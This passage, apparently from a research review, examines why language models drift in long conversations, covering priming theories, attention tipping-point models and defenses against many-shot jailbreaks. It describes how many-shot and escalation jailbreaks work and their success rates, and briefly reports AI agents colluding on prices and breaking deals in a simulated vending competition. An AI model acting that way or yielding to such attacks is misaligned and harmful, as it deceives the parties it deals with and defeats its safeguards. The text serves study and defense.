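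The breakdowns had no clear relation to a full context window. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its 30,000-token window filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, which is weak evidence by itself because with nine points the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75. The timing is more informative, because the context stops growing once the window is full, so growing length can't trigger a breakdown weeks later. The loss of old messages still could, if the agent eventually needs information that has dropped out.

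Context length may also have had some effect. In tests of GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, agents with larger windows did worse. Each setting had only five runs, and results varied widely between them.

Newer models can keep a business going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor to the original test that lasts a full simulated year and adds problems such as dishonest suppliers. In a year-long competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The best average in the original test was $2,218, though the rules were different, and an average could still hide an occasional breakdown. The Vending Times report is mainly about misconduct. For example, GPT-5.6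 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Unlike losing track of a delivery, this kind of misconduct requires the agent to stay coherent.

### A formula for sudden tipping

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, proposed that attention itself can cause an abrupt change in a model's outputs. They derived a formula for a single attention head that produces either "good" or "bad" outputs. In their model, each piece of text is a vector. The head takes a weighted average of the vectors so far, and the next output is whichever of the two options has the larger dot product with that average. In one example, the head produced ten good outputs and then only bad ones.

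The tip happens if a good output's vector has a larger dot product with the bad vector than with itself. Each good output then moves the average toward a point where the bad option wins, while the prompt holds it back. In words, the formula is

good outputs before the tip = prompt's push toward good / each good output's push toward bad

and the result is rounded up to a whole number. Any good outputs already in the prompt count toward the total.

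A later paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), gives an example with two-dimensional vectors: (0.4, −0.3) for a piece of the prompt, (0.8, 0) for good and (0.9, 0.5) for bad. The prompt's dot product is 0.32 with good and 0.21 with bad, so it favors good by 0.11. A good output's dot product is 0.64 with itself and 0.72 with bad, so it favors bad by 0.08. Each difference is multiplied by its attention weight, which is proportional to e^0.32 for the prompt and e^0.64 for a good output if the formula's scaling factor is one. If the prompt consists of two such pieces, their weighted differences add up to 0.303 in favor of good, and each good output subtracts 0.152. The total turns negative after two good outputs, so the third output is bad.

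Other text in the conversation can move this point. The table adds two neutral passages whose vectors lean slightly toward the bad option, (0.2, 0.2), or away from it, (−0.2, −0.2).

| Earlier text | Push toward good | Good outputs before the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.303 | 2 |
| With passages leaning toward bad | 0.021 | 1 |
| With passages leaning away from bad | 0.507 | 4 |

This resembles the history term in the additive model, because earlier text changes how close the system is to the tipping point before it visibly tips. But the formula predicts that good outputs bring the bad one closer, whereas in the belief model each polite reply makes an insult less likely.

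The condition for a delayed tip is also hard to meet. It can never hold if the good and bad vectors have the same length, because no vector of that length has a larger dot product with the good vector than the good vector has with itself. The prediction therefore depends on differences in length as well as direction. Real transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors, a step the simple formula omits.

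The 2026 paper tested the idea on six models with 124 to 410 million weights, including GPT-2. These models are tiny by current standards, and developers hadn't trained them to act as safe assistants. The paper represented good and bad answers by averaging the activations for six phrases of each kind. In 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, the vectors and a reading of the sentences agreed on whether bad output appeared. Both failures involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" is true, but its vector is close to that of the false claim that the Earth is flat.

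The bad output came immediately in 13 of the 18 cases, so a rule that always predicted immediate bad output would have been right most of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that the formula can predict when bad output will come after a delay. "Bad" also included off-topic or repetitive text, which small models often produce anyway.

*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the theory to many layers. In this version, the tip depends on how much of the model's current internal vector still comes from the prompt. With the vectors above, the model tips to the bad option once this share falls below 42%. More layers can delay the tip because each one brings in more of the prompt. Across seven models with up to 12 billion weights, the extended theory correctly sorted 19 of 21 cases into immediate or delayed tips, without fitting any numbers to the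 individual models.

To get a formula they could solve, the researchers used one attention head per layer, removed the rescaling, ignored the order of the tokens and left out the multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately after attention in each block. They then reduced GPT-2 to its attention steps and showed that it still fell into repetition. Attention alone can therefore produce a sudden change in output, but the result doesn't show that attention causes the changes people see in a modern chatbot.

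Three fixed vectors are a particularly rough substitute for a long conversation. Gemma's direction for factuality could reverse as the conversation changed, so the vectors for "good" and "bad" may not keep their meaning from one turn to the next. The simple version also predicts that bad output continues indefinitely, but models in the medical conversations and the vending machine runs sometimes recovered. And if good outputs generally pushed a model toward bad ones, a hundred correct answers should have made a mistake more likely, but they hardly did in the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

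## Priming in people compared with mechanisms in transformers

In psychology, priming is the effect of an earlier stimulus on the response to a later one. A model that becomes more likely to insult a user after a long quarrel seems to fit this definition, so a theory of priming might explain why its threshold for erratic behavior fell. But psychologists have several such theories, which make different predictions. The theories also describe brains, which change as they take in language, while a model's weights stay fixed during a chat.

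The evidence for priming in people also varies in quality. Many experiments have shown that a word can make a related word easier to recognize, and that a sentence can influence the grammar of the next one. Social priming researchers made the bolder claim that subtle cues change people's behavior, and some of their best-known results failed to replicate. In 1996, for example, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing and found no effect. A comparison with language models should therefore start from the research on words and grammar.

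### Logogens

The logogen model is the closest psychological counterpart to a lowered threshold. In *Interaction of Information in Word Recognition*, Morton (1969) proposed that people have a separate detector, called a logogen, for each word they know. A logogen collects evidence for its word from any source, including the letters on a page and the meaning of the sentence so far. When the evidence passes a threshold, the word becomes available as a response.

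Suppose the logogen for "butter" has a threshold of 6 units. Someone who sees the word alone on a blurred screen must get all 6 units from the letters. If the person has just read "She spread the toast with", the sentence might supply 4 units, so the letters need to supply only 2. In the additive model, the threshold corresponds to a baseline of −6, the sentence to the history term, and the letters to the cue.

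In Morton's theory, seeing a word also temporarily lowers the threshold of its logogen, so the person needs less visual information to recognize it again. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 2 has the same effect on the next response as adding 4 units of evidence, because only the difference between evidence and threshold matters. The two changes are also equivalent in the additive model, so "the context lowered the threshold" and "the context added evidence" describe the same change.

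Morton's theory matches the arithmetic of a lowered threshold in a language model better than it matches the mechanism. A token's score is something like a logogen's count, because text anywhere in the context can raise or lower it. But a token doesn't have to reach a fixed score to appear, and the 50% threshold in experiments on models is a point the experimenter picks on a smooth curve. A logogen also keeps its lowered threshold from one word to the next, while a model computes the effect of earlier words from the text.

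### Spreading activation

In 1975 Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus described memory as a network of linked concepts. Reading "doctor" activates the concept of a doctor, and the activation spreads along the links to related concepts such as "nurse", weakening with distance and fading with time. This would explain why people decide faster that "nurse" is a word after reading "doctor" than after reading "bread". If the theory applied to chatbots, a quarrel would make hostile language more likely, but less so on subjects that have little to do with the quarrel.

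Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, adapted the word-recognition test for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. They measured the model's confidence instead of its response time, because a model's response time depends on the amount of text and not on how hard the question is. They asked whether a string of letters could form a word and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". To make the task harder, they put 5 to 15 spaces between the letters. A related or unrelated word came before the question, in one of three formats. The table gives the average confidence for four-letter words.

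| How the first word appeared | Unrelated word | Related word |
|---|---|---|
| In a statement that it is a word | 56% | 76% |
| As the answer to an earlier question | 78% | 85% |
| Alone, with no explanation | 79% | 74% |

A related word helped in the first two formats. In the third, it lowered confidence for four-letter words and made no clear difference for longer ones. If activation spread automatically between related concepts, the related word should have helped in all three formats, since the two words were equally related each time. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the model may give more attention to a word that the text presents as relevant to the question. The experiment used only one model, but it shows that a related word in the context isn't always enough to produce priming.

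### Two explanations of structural priming

English speakers commonly describe giving with either a double-object sentence ("The girl gave the boy the ball") or a prepositional one ("The girl gave the ball to the boy"). People who have just heard one form are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even with entirely different words, an effect called structural priming.

In 1998, Martin Pickering and Holly Branigan proposed the residual activation account, in which a sentence form stays active for a while after use, making it easier to use again. Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock argued in 2006 that priming is a form of learning. In their account, a listener predicts how a sentence will continue, then adjusts later expectations in proportion to how wrong the prediction was.

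The two accounts disagree about rare sentence forms. For the form that has just occurred, error-driven learning can be written as

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (1 − old expectation)

The part in parentheses is the prediction error. With a rate of 0.1, a form that the listener expected 80% of the time rises to 82%, while one expected 20% of the time rises to 28%, so the rarer form has four times the effect. The basic residual activation account predicts no such difference, because using a form activates it regardless of how likely it was beforehand.

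Experiments on people have found that rarer forms prime more strongly, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect. For example, "give" usually appears in double-object sentences, so "gave the ball to the boy" has a larger effect on a listener's next sentence than "gave the boy the ball". This is evidence for error-driven learning, but it doesn't rule out residual activation as a second process, and some psychologists think people use both.

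### Structural priming in language models

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured structural priming by comparing the probability of the same target sentence after two different sentences:

priming effect = log P(target | same form) − log P(target | other form)

The two earlier sentences had the same meaning and differed only in form, and they shared no nouns or verbs with the target. In GPT-2 Large, the sentence with the matching form made the target more likely than the other did in 60.5% to 81.0% of pairs, depending on the form, where 50% would mean no preference. Nonsensical sentences such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" had a weaker effect, which reversed for some forms. GPT-2's priming therefore depended more on meaning than priming in people does, since nonsense primes people about as well as ordinary sentences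 do.

Two further experiments resemble the tests of conversation history. Sinclair and colleagues put short neutral sentences, such as "you might come", between the prime and the target, and found that the effect weakened as the prime moved further back. The total length stayed the same, so the position of the prime must have mattered. The effect also grew steadily as they increased the number of matching sentences from one to five. But they compared every set with a single sentence of the other form, so some of the growth might come from having more simple sentences in the context, whatever their form. Comparing five matching sentences with five of the other form would remove this problem.

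Those experiments measured the probability of sentences that the researchers had written. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven small open models finish sentences such as "The student sent the". All seven used the double-object and prepositional forms more often after a sentence of the same form, even when the two sentences were unrelated in meaning. The rarer double-object form had the larger relative increase, but the more common prepositional form gained more percentage points.

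Pucci and colleagues connect the larger relative increase for rarer forms with the inverse frequency effect, but adding the same amount to the log-odds of every form would produce the same pattern. Adding 1, for example, raises a probability of 2% to 5.3% and a probability of 20% to 40.5%. The rarer form becomes 2.6 times as likely and the more common one twice as likely, although the more common one gains far more percentage points. Residual activation could cause such a constant increase, so the result doesn't show that the models were responding to a prediction error.

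Priming was generally stronger when the second sentence began with a person mentioned in the first. This could be because priming works better within a coherent story, or because the second sentence repeated a word from the first, which strengthens priming by itself. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

### Testing for the inverse frequency effect

A better test varies how surprising the earlier sentence is and measures the effect on similar targets. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) ran this test on models including GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Earlier sentences had a larger effect when the model assigned them a lower probability or when they used a verb in its less common form. The strongest predictor was whether the two sentences shared words. Even repeating "the" or "to" made a large difference,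 while these small words seem to matter little in people. Together, the predictors explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) used the effect in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* to test what kind of learning happens in a model's context. They first measured a given model's preference for the prepositional form with each of 22 verbs. They then put a sentence with one of these verbs before a target sentence with a different verb and measured the model's preference for the prepositional form in the target.

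The inverse frequency effect predicts that this preference falls as the first verb's own preference for the prepositional form rises. Such a verb makes a double-object sentence more surprising, which strengthens priming toward the double object, and makes a prepositional sentence less surprising, which weakens priming toward the prepositional form. The table shows the slopes for sentences with pronouns, such as "gave him a book". A slope of −0.10 means the preference would fall by 10 percentage points between a verb that never favors the prepositional form and one that always does.

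| Model | After a double-object sentence | After a prepositional sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | −0.037 (could be zero) | 0.011 (could be zero) |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.099 | −0.059 |
| GPT-3 | −0.078 | −0.078 |

In sentences without pronouns, the slopes for Llama 2 and GPT-3 were also negative, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero. Zhou and colleagues conclude that learning from context involves an implicit error signal, at least in larger models. The three model families also differ in their training data, so size may not explain the difference in their results. One of GPT-3's slopes was also shallower than Llama 2 13B's, even though GPT-3 is much larger.

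Another explanation is imitation. People show the inverse frequency effect when they speak and write, so it appears in the text that models learn from. Jumelet and colleagues point out that a model could learn it during training. The model would then reproduce the result of error-driven learning without computing any error in the chat. Larger models are better at learning subtle patterns, so this explanation also predicts a stronger effect in them. Researchers could compare the explanations by training a model on artificial text that lacks the effect and checking whether the model still shows it.

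### Verb bias and steering vectors

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the error signal in a model's activations. They gave Llama models sequences of sentences with the same verb and form and recorded the activations at the last sentence's verb. They averaged these activations over ten such sequences to get a steering vector for each combination of verb and form. They then added the vector to the activations for a new sentence with no sentences before it.

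From layer 15 of 40 onward in Llama 2 13B, the vectors produced ordinary priming with every verb. Whether a vector came from a prepositional or a double-object sentence, it made the model favor that same form. The researchers also found a direction that represents verb bias, a verb's preference for one form over the other. When they edited the vectors to reverse each verb's bias, the relation between verb bias and priming also reversed, so the direction had a causal effect.

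Vectors from verbs that favor the prepositional form pushed the model more toward that form. This is the opposite of the inverse frequency effect, which error-driven learning predicts. The researchers also found an error signal in the vectors by combining the verb's bias with the form of the sentence. Editing this signal changed the model's choices as error-driven learning predicts, but the unedited vectors did not have that effect.

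In this experiment, adding a steering vector acted like residual activation, because it carried over a preference without adjusting for surprise. This suggests that steering reproduces only part of the earlier text's effect, which is compatible with the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, where steering and examples are separate terms in a sum. But the vectors in this experiment came from one position in the sentence, and the researchers who ran it acknowledge that vectors from other positions might include the missing part.

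### Residual activation and adaptation together

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) uses sentences for which the two psychological accounts predict opposite effects. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, until "ran" shows that "the deer" begins a new clause. If the first reading stays active, the reader should be more likely to take "the baby" as the object of "washed" in a later sentence beginning "While the nurse washed the baby". The reader should be less likely to do so if they learn from the error.

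Ding measured this in 22 open models with 124 million to 70 billion weights. Ding included versions with a comma and versions with verbs such as "slept", which can't take an object, to separate the effect of the first reading from that of the missing comma. The abandoned reading raised the log-odds of an object reading in the next sentence by 0.72 on average, which was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was the object. When 12 of the models wrote their own continuations, the share with an object rose by 5.0 percentage points.

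The same sentences also had the opposite effect. The more surprising "ran" was, the less strongly most of the models predicted an object in another misleading sentence. Residual activation describes the first result, and error-driven learning describes the second. The same text can therefore push later behavior in opposite directions, and which effect is larger depends on what the experimenter measures.

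Ding then replaced the activations for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is never an object. This left 37% of the abandoned reading's effect on average across nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the activations for "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. A transformer computes its activations for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and doesn't revise them afterward, so later words can still draw on the mistaken reading through attention. This gives a physical explanation for residual activation in a model. Nothing has to stay active over time, because the old activations remain available as long as the text is in the context.

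A statement may also keep influencing a model after it has been explicitly corrected. In another test, the context said that a meeting was on Thursday, then corrected the day to Monday. Eight of nine models gave Thursday more probability relative to Monday than when the context gave Thursday as the day of a different event. The difference was 0.6 to 2.3 in log-odds. The models may still have answered "Monday" most of the time, but this lingering influence could help explain why the effect of pressure persisted in Shnaidman's experiment after the user told the model to ignore it.

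### What each account predicts

The table compares residual activation and error-driven learning, in the form psychologists proposed for people, with Bayesian inference and attention competition, in which pieces of text compete for a limited total of attention.

| | Residual activation | Error-driven learning | Bayesian inference | Attention competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the effect fade? | Yes, with time | Not with time, but later learning can reverse it | Only if later text outweighs it | Only as more text intervenes |
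| What happens if the earlier text is deleted? | Effect lasts for a while | Effect lasts | Effect disappears | Effect disappears |
| Does a script by someone else work? | Yes | Yes, and better if it is surprising | Yes, if it is evidence about the assistant | Yes |
| Do surprising examples act more strongly? | No | Yes | Yes, if another hypothesis explains them better | Not in general |
| Does the effect transfer to other topics? | To related topics | To cases with the same pattern | Widely after varied examples | Mostly to similar text |
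| Can history push the opposite way? | No | Yes, after a failed prediction | Yes, if it supports another hypothesis | Yes, if it leans toward the other behavior |

The first two rows rule out the psychological theories in their literal form. A model works only from the transcript, so an effect can't fade with time while the text stays the same, and it doesn't outlast the text, as Shnaidman's deletion test confirmed. Only analogues of the two theories remain. In one, stored activations take the place of lingering activity, and in the other, the computation over the context resembles a step of learning.

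Priming faded when Sinclair and colleagues inserted neutral sentences. Competition for attention predicts this. The simplest Bayesian account doesn't, because a neutral sentence such as "you might come" isn't evidence against either sentence form. However, a Bayesian reader that allowed for a change of writer or subject would also give less weight to older text.

Replaying a script does little to separate the four accounts, since all of them allow a script to have an effect. Lampinen and colleagues found broadly similar changes when Gemma processed someone else's conversation and when it took part in its own. Under simple error-driven learning, someone else's conversation should have a stronger effect, because a model usually gives another system's replies a lower probability than its own. The comparison used only one conversation, so it could have missed a modest difference.

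The inverse frequency effect counts against residual activation as the only process, but it doesn't favor error-driven learning over Bayesian inference. Suppose a reader's expectation about a sentence form carries as much weight as nine earlier sentences. After one more sentence of that form, Bayes' rule gives

new expectation = (9 × old expectation + 1) / 10

An expectation of 80% rises to 82%, and one of 20% rises to 28%. Error-driven learning with a rate of 0.1 gave the same figures.

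Evidence on transfer is mixed. In the many-shot experiments by Anil and colleagues, examples affected a request from a new category only if they were varied, which fits the Bayesian account best. The stronger priming within a coherent story and the weaker carryover that Simhi and colleagues found after shuffling topics fit residual activation and attention competition better, though both results have other possible explanations.

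Conversation history can also make a model less likely to show a behavior. In Jordan's experiment, one harmless question made all nine models less willing to give a critical opinion. Residual activation can't easily explain this, because the context contained no earlier refusal to repeat. A Bayesian account can explain it if the question was evidence that the assistant is strictly factual.

### Whether priming explains the failures

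Language models show priming for words and sentence forms, but most of the evidence comes from small or older models processing plain text, and in GPT-3 the effect depended on the format. These effects alone do not establish that priming explains models' failures in long conversations.

The argument also assumes that the failures occur because earlier text makes similar text more likely. This is true of many-shot jailbreaks, self-conditioning and a chatbot that keeps endorsing a delusion, but not of a model that loses track of an instruction because too much text has come after it. Nor is it true of a model that gives too little weight to a user's dangerous plan, as may have happened in the medical conversations that Jamil and Schmitt studied.

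Even where the pattern matches, the mechanism may differ. In Ding's experiments, two similar effects took different routes through the model. The abandoned reading of a sentence affected later text directly from the activations for the noun. In six of nine models, a fact that was later corrected instead affected the answer through the text that came after it, including the correction. If grammar and simple facts can persist in different ways, there is little reason to assume that grammar and harmful behavior persist in the same way. A researcher could test this by disabling the attention heads that carry structural priming and checking whether a many-shot jailbreak also becomes less effective.

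The size of the effects doesn't settle the matter. In Ding's experiment, one misleading sentence added 0.72 to the log-odds. The same increase would raise the probability of a behavior from 0.25% to only about 0.5%. But effects can accumulate. In the replication by Ackerman and Panickssery, four examples added about 3.6 to the log-odds of an insult, or 0.9 per example. That is similar to the increase per sentence in Ding's experiment, though the tasks have little in common.

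Finally, "priming" names an effect, so saying that a quarrel primed a model to insult the user adds little to saying that the quarrel made an insult more likely. The claim explains the insult only if it specifies a process, such as residual activation or error-driven learning, from which further predictions follow.

### Different levels of description

Some of these accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Bayesian inference describes which conclusion the evidence in the context supports. Error-driven learning describes how expectations are updated step by step, and attention is part of the mechanism that could carry out those steps. A many-shot jailbreak could therefore follow a Bayesian curve overall while working through attention to stored activations.

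The two theories of structural priming may correspond to different mechanisms in a transformer. Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest that steering vectors correspond to residual activation. The error-driven part of priming may instead resemble a temporary change in how the model's layers process text, while the stored weights stay the same. Their experiments didn't test this hypothesis, but it would explain how a model could show both kinds of priming.

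The accounts conflict when they predict different behavior, as they do for the order of the examples. Suppose a context contains ten examples of polite replies and ten of rude ones, and each kind starts with an expected share of 50%. Under the Bayesian formula above, the expected share of rude replies after all twenty is still 50% in either order. Under error-driven learning with a rate of 0.1, it is 71% if the rude replies come last and 29% if they come first. A strong effect of order would count against the simple Bayesian account, but it wouldn't establish error-driven learning, because attention that favors recent text would produce the same result. To distinguish between those two explanations, the experimenter would also have to vary how surprising the examples are while keeping their positions fixed.

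## Defenses and the explanations behind them

Most defenses are based on an explanation of why the model misbehaves. If old mistakes cause new ones, deleting the old ones should help. If an instruction loses influence because thousands of tokens follow it, repeating it should help. Testing a defense can therefore also test an explanation, unless competing explanations predict the same result. Every defense also has drawbacks, such as lost information or needless refusals.

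### Removing text

Deleting text from the context works whatever the mechanism, as Shnaidman's test confirmed, because text that is no longer there can't affect the reply. For the same reason, a successful fresh start is little evidence of why the conversation went wrong.

A fresh start discards what the conversation had established. Tannenbaum found that in about half of conversations, the last message left out a relevant detail that the user had given earlier. The discarded context can also include a reason for caution. If a user has said they plan to treat a dental abscess without a doctor, a later question about normal doses is risky, but after a fresh start the model no longer has the message that shows the risk.

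A sliding window is a compromise that keeps only the most recent turns. Sinha and colleagues tried it on Gemma 3 12B in their running-total task, where a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. The smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. If a model makes a mistake in 2% of turns, a history of 100 turns has a 13% chance of containing no mistakes, while a window of five turns has a 90% chance.

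The task suits this defense unusually well because the latest reply already contains the running total, so the model needs no older replies. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window works only when a task doesn't depend on distant information. In Serval's task, a model with a window of 50 steps couldn't recognize a code from 300 steps earlier.

A smaller window also shortens the context, so the improvement doesn't show whether the mistakes or the length caused the problem. The experiment with artificial histories is better evidence about the effect of the mistakes.

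A window also doesn't remove the newest mistake. When Serval raised one count by 10, the model continued from the wrong number, and it would do the same if that number were the only one in its window. A behavior can also continue after its trigger has left the window if the model keeps repeating it. One vending machine agent wrote hundreds of despairing messages, and by the end, the event that set them off may well have dropped out of its window.

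Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They estimate that about 48% of failures in simulated household tasks, 33% in online shopping and 20% in a test of general assistants resembled it. These figures are rough because they classified the failures by hand. A simple window would remove an agent's earlier mistakes, but it would also remove information the agent needs, such as which rooms of a house it has already searched.

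### Summaries and memory

A summary removes most of the old text but keeps old information. Whether it also removes the old text's influence depends on how that text was affecting the model. If the model was copying the wording and format of its earlier replies, a summary in neutral language should weaken the effect. But if the model was treating the conversation as evidence about what kind of assistant it is, a single sentence could preserve most of that evidence, such as "The assistant has told the user that it is awake and loves them."

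The evidence is indirect. Political texts changed Grok 4's positions just as often after Geng and colleagues removed the most relevant sentences. A summary might likewise leave out every questionable claim and still pass on the overall viewpoint. In Margolin's silver market, inherited messages clearly affected what the agent said but not what it traded, so the influence of inherited text may depend on what the experimenter measures.

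Who writes the summary also matters, because the same model often writes it late in the conversation, after any drift has happened. A chatbot that has spent a week endorsing a user's theory might record the theory as the user's discovery. If a memory feature then places this note at the start of the next chat, the model begins with that claim in its context, even though the user believes they have started afresh.

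Clearing each conversation would give limited protection against harms that develop over many sessions if notes carried the relationship from one session to the next. Salmani and Lewis cite press and court accounts of people who died by suicide after weeks or months of conversations with companion chatbots, although these accounts don't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths.

An experimenter could test this by sending the same cue after the full transcript, after a summary by the drifted model, after a summary by a separate model, and in a fresh chat. If the behavior were as common after the drifted model's summary as after the transcript, but rarer after the separate model's summary, the cause would be the way the drifted model described events.

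### Reminders

Adding text keeps the conversation intact, but the earlier text still influences the model and can weaken the effect of the new text. In Shnaidman's experiment, telling the model to ignore the earlier pressure worked far less well than deleting it.

The wording of a correction also matters. In the therapy-style interviews, telling chatbots to disregard their earlier self-descriptions helped, but contradicting those descriptions while repeating their themes had no detectable effect.

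Reminding models of the original goal has helped modestly. In the simulated customer conversations that Dongre and colleagues ran, two reminders raised an AI judge's ratings by 16 to 27%, but the replies' similarity in meaning to the reference model's hardly changed. The paper reports two different ratings for Llama-3.1-8B without reminders, 2.8 in the main results and 4.1 in another table. Ratings rise by about half a point with reminders in both, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

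A reminder can also enforce the wrong instruction. In the rewriting task, the "drift" was partly the model following the user's most recent request, to write less formally, and the reminder brought back the original rules. That is useful if a company set the rules and the user isn't allowed to change them, but people change their minds in ordinary conversation.

Serval's reminder of the correct count worked much better, but it relied on a program that always had the correct answer, and no such program exists for a conversation about whether to leave a job.

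### The warning that cut attacks from 61% to 2%

The largest measured effect of adding text to the input comes from the 2024 many-shot research by Anil and colleagues. Their attack used 205 examples, ended in a request that involved deception, and succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals before the attack reduced the success rate to 54%, while adding a warning about jailbreaks both before and after it reduced the rate to 2%.

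The refusals lowered the log-odds by about 0.3 and the warning by about 4.3. The belief model's counting rule predicts a small effect for refusals, because a few of them can't outweigh 205 examples of compliance. With the values in the earlier worked example, ten refusals would reduce the evidence from 14.3 to 13.3. A warning isn't an example, so the counting rule doesn't cover it, but a Bayesian reader could treat it as strong evidence that the dialogue is an attack.

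Position could also explain the result. Part of the warning came after the examples, close to where the reply begins, while all the refusals came before them. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could put the refusals last and the warning only at the start.

A fixed warning may also stop working when an attack is long enough. Suppose the log-odds of compliance start at −6 and grow with the square root of the number of examples, and the probability of compliance reaches 61% at 205 examples. Without a warning, the probability passes 50% at about 180 examples. A warning that always subtracts 4.3 from the log-odds would only raise that point to about 530. Anil and colleagues found a similar benefit from the warning on shorter attacks, but this doesn't show whether the benefit holds on longer ones.

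The result covers only one category of request. Anil and colleagues left the defense's effect on useful work for later research. A warning on every long input might make a model suspicious of harmless examples, such as 200 customer emails with sample replies. A classifier that first picks out suspicious inputs would reduce this risk. The successful methods that Anil and colleagues describe for general readers involve classification as well as changes to the prompt.

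### One refusal at the end

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that places a single refusal after the user's request. The defense relies on the idea that examples in the context shift the model's activations roughly as a few steps of training on them would, although the weights stay fixed.

To support this idea, they gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same harmful request after different numbers of harmful examples and recorded the activations at the last token. The activations lay among those for other harmful requests after one example, moved progressively toward those for harmless requests after two, four and eight, and lay among them after 16. Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen a similar shift during gradual escalation, so quite different attacks may work in the same way, by making the model represent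 a harmful request as harmless.

In simplified form, their equation for the shift is

shift ≈ −(η / N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here gᵢ is the effect that a training step on example i would have on the request's activations, N is the number of examples, and η is the step size. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

The right side of the equation is an average, which is a problem for the theory. If every example pushes equally hard in the same direction, the average is the same for one example as for a hundred. The equation explains a growing shift only if η grows with N, and Chen and colleagues don't derive such growth.

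They treat the refusal as a push in the opposite direction, added to the shift at the request. Taken literally, this can't happen in the models they tested, because later text doesn't change the activations of earlier tokens. A refusal placed after the request can affect only the tokens that follow it, including the ones from which the reply starts. The defense could therefore work well, but for a different reason than the equation gives.

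Chen and colleagues report that this defense substantially reduced the success of attacks that rely on context, while preserving the models' general and long-context abilities. They tested it against gradual escalation and many-shot attacks, on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The defense only requires adding text, so users can apply it to closed models like these, whose weights aren't public.

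If a single refusal at the end works much better than several at the start, the effects of examples don't simply add up, because a sum doesn't depend on order. The 2024 result for refusals at the start suggests that order does matter, though it comes from a different model and different examples. A version of the theory that gives later examples more weight could explain the difference, and so could attention that favors recent text.

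### What training changes

Training can make a many-shot attack harder in two ways, which are easiest to see on a graph with logarithmic scales. If K is zero, the power law becomes

log(−log P) = log C − α log n

where −log P is understood as an average. Plotted against log n, this is a straight line. Its intercept, log C, is the height of the line at one example, and its slope is −α. A higher line means a less likely harmful reply. Training can raise the whole line, or it can make the line flatter so that extra examples do less.

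The table starts from the earlier illustration with C = 8 and α = 0.5 and gives the probability of the harmful reply.

| | 1 example | 64 examples | 256 examples | 4,096 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.03% | 37% | 61% | 88% |
| Higher intercept (C = 16) | 0.00001% | 14% | 37% | 78% |
| Flatter slope (α = 0.25) | 0.03% | 5.9% | 14% | 37% |

With a single example, raising the intercept looks very effective, while flattening the slope seems to change nothing. By 64 examples, the flatter slope is safer. If α were zero, extra examples would have no effect.

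Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary safety training raised the intercept and left the slope about the same. They then trained models on harmless replies to attacks of up to ten examples. Supervised training, in which the model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards them, gave the same result. The attack needed more examples but still worked with enough of them.

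A higher intercept may be enough to stop the attack if the context window is short. At α = 0.5, each unit added to the intercept multiplies the number of examples needed by about 7.4, so they may no longer fit in the window. Anil and colleagues call a shorter window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but users could no longer work with long documents.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

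Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result with Llama-3.1-8B by combining two defenses. The first was fine-tuning on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks that contained 8 to 65 examples of bad behavior but ended in an appropriate reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

The second defense was input cleaning. If the user's text contains the special markers that label speakers, software removes them, so an invented dialogue doesn't have the same format as real turns. An attacker then has to use made-up labels. Half of the attacks in the training data used such labels, so the model also learned to resist those attacks.

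The table gives the share of replies that two AI judges called inappropriate after 48 examples.

| Behavior | No defense | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |
| Harmful questions, first set | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Cleaning was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect cleaning worked partly because such a small model had trouble following made-up labels. If so, it would help less with larger models. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the labels moved the intercept but not the slope.

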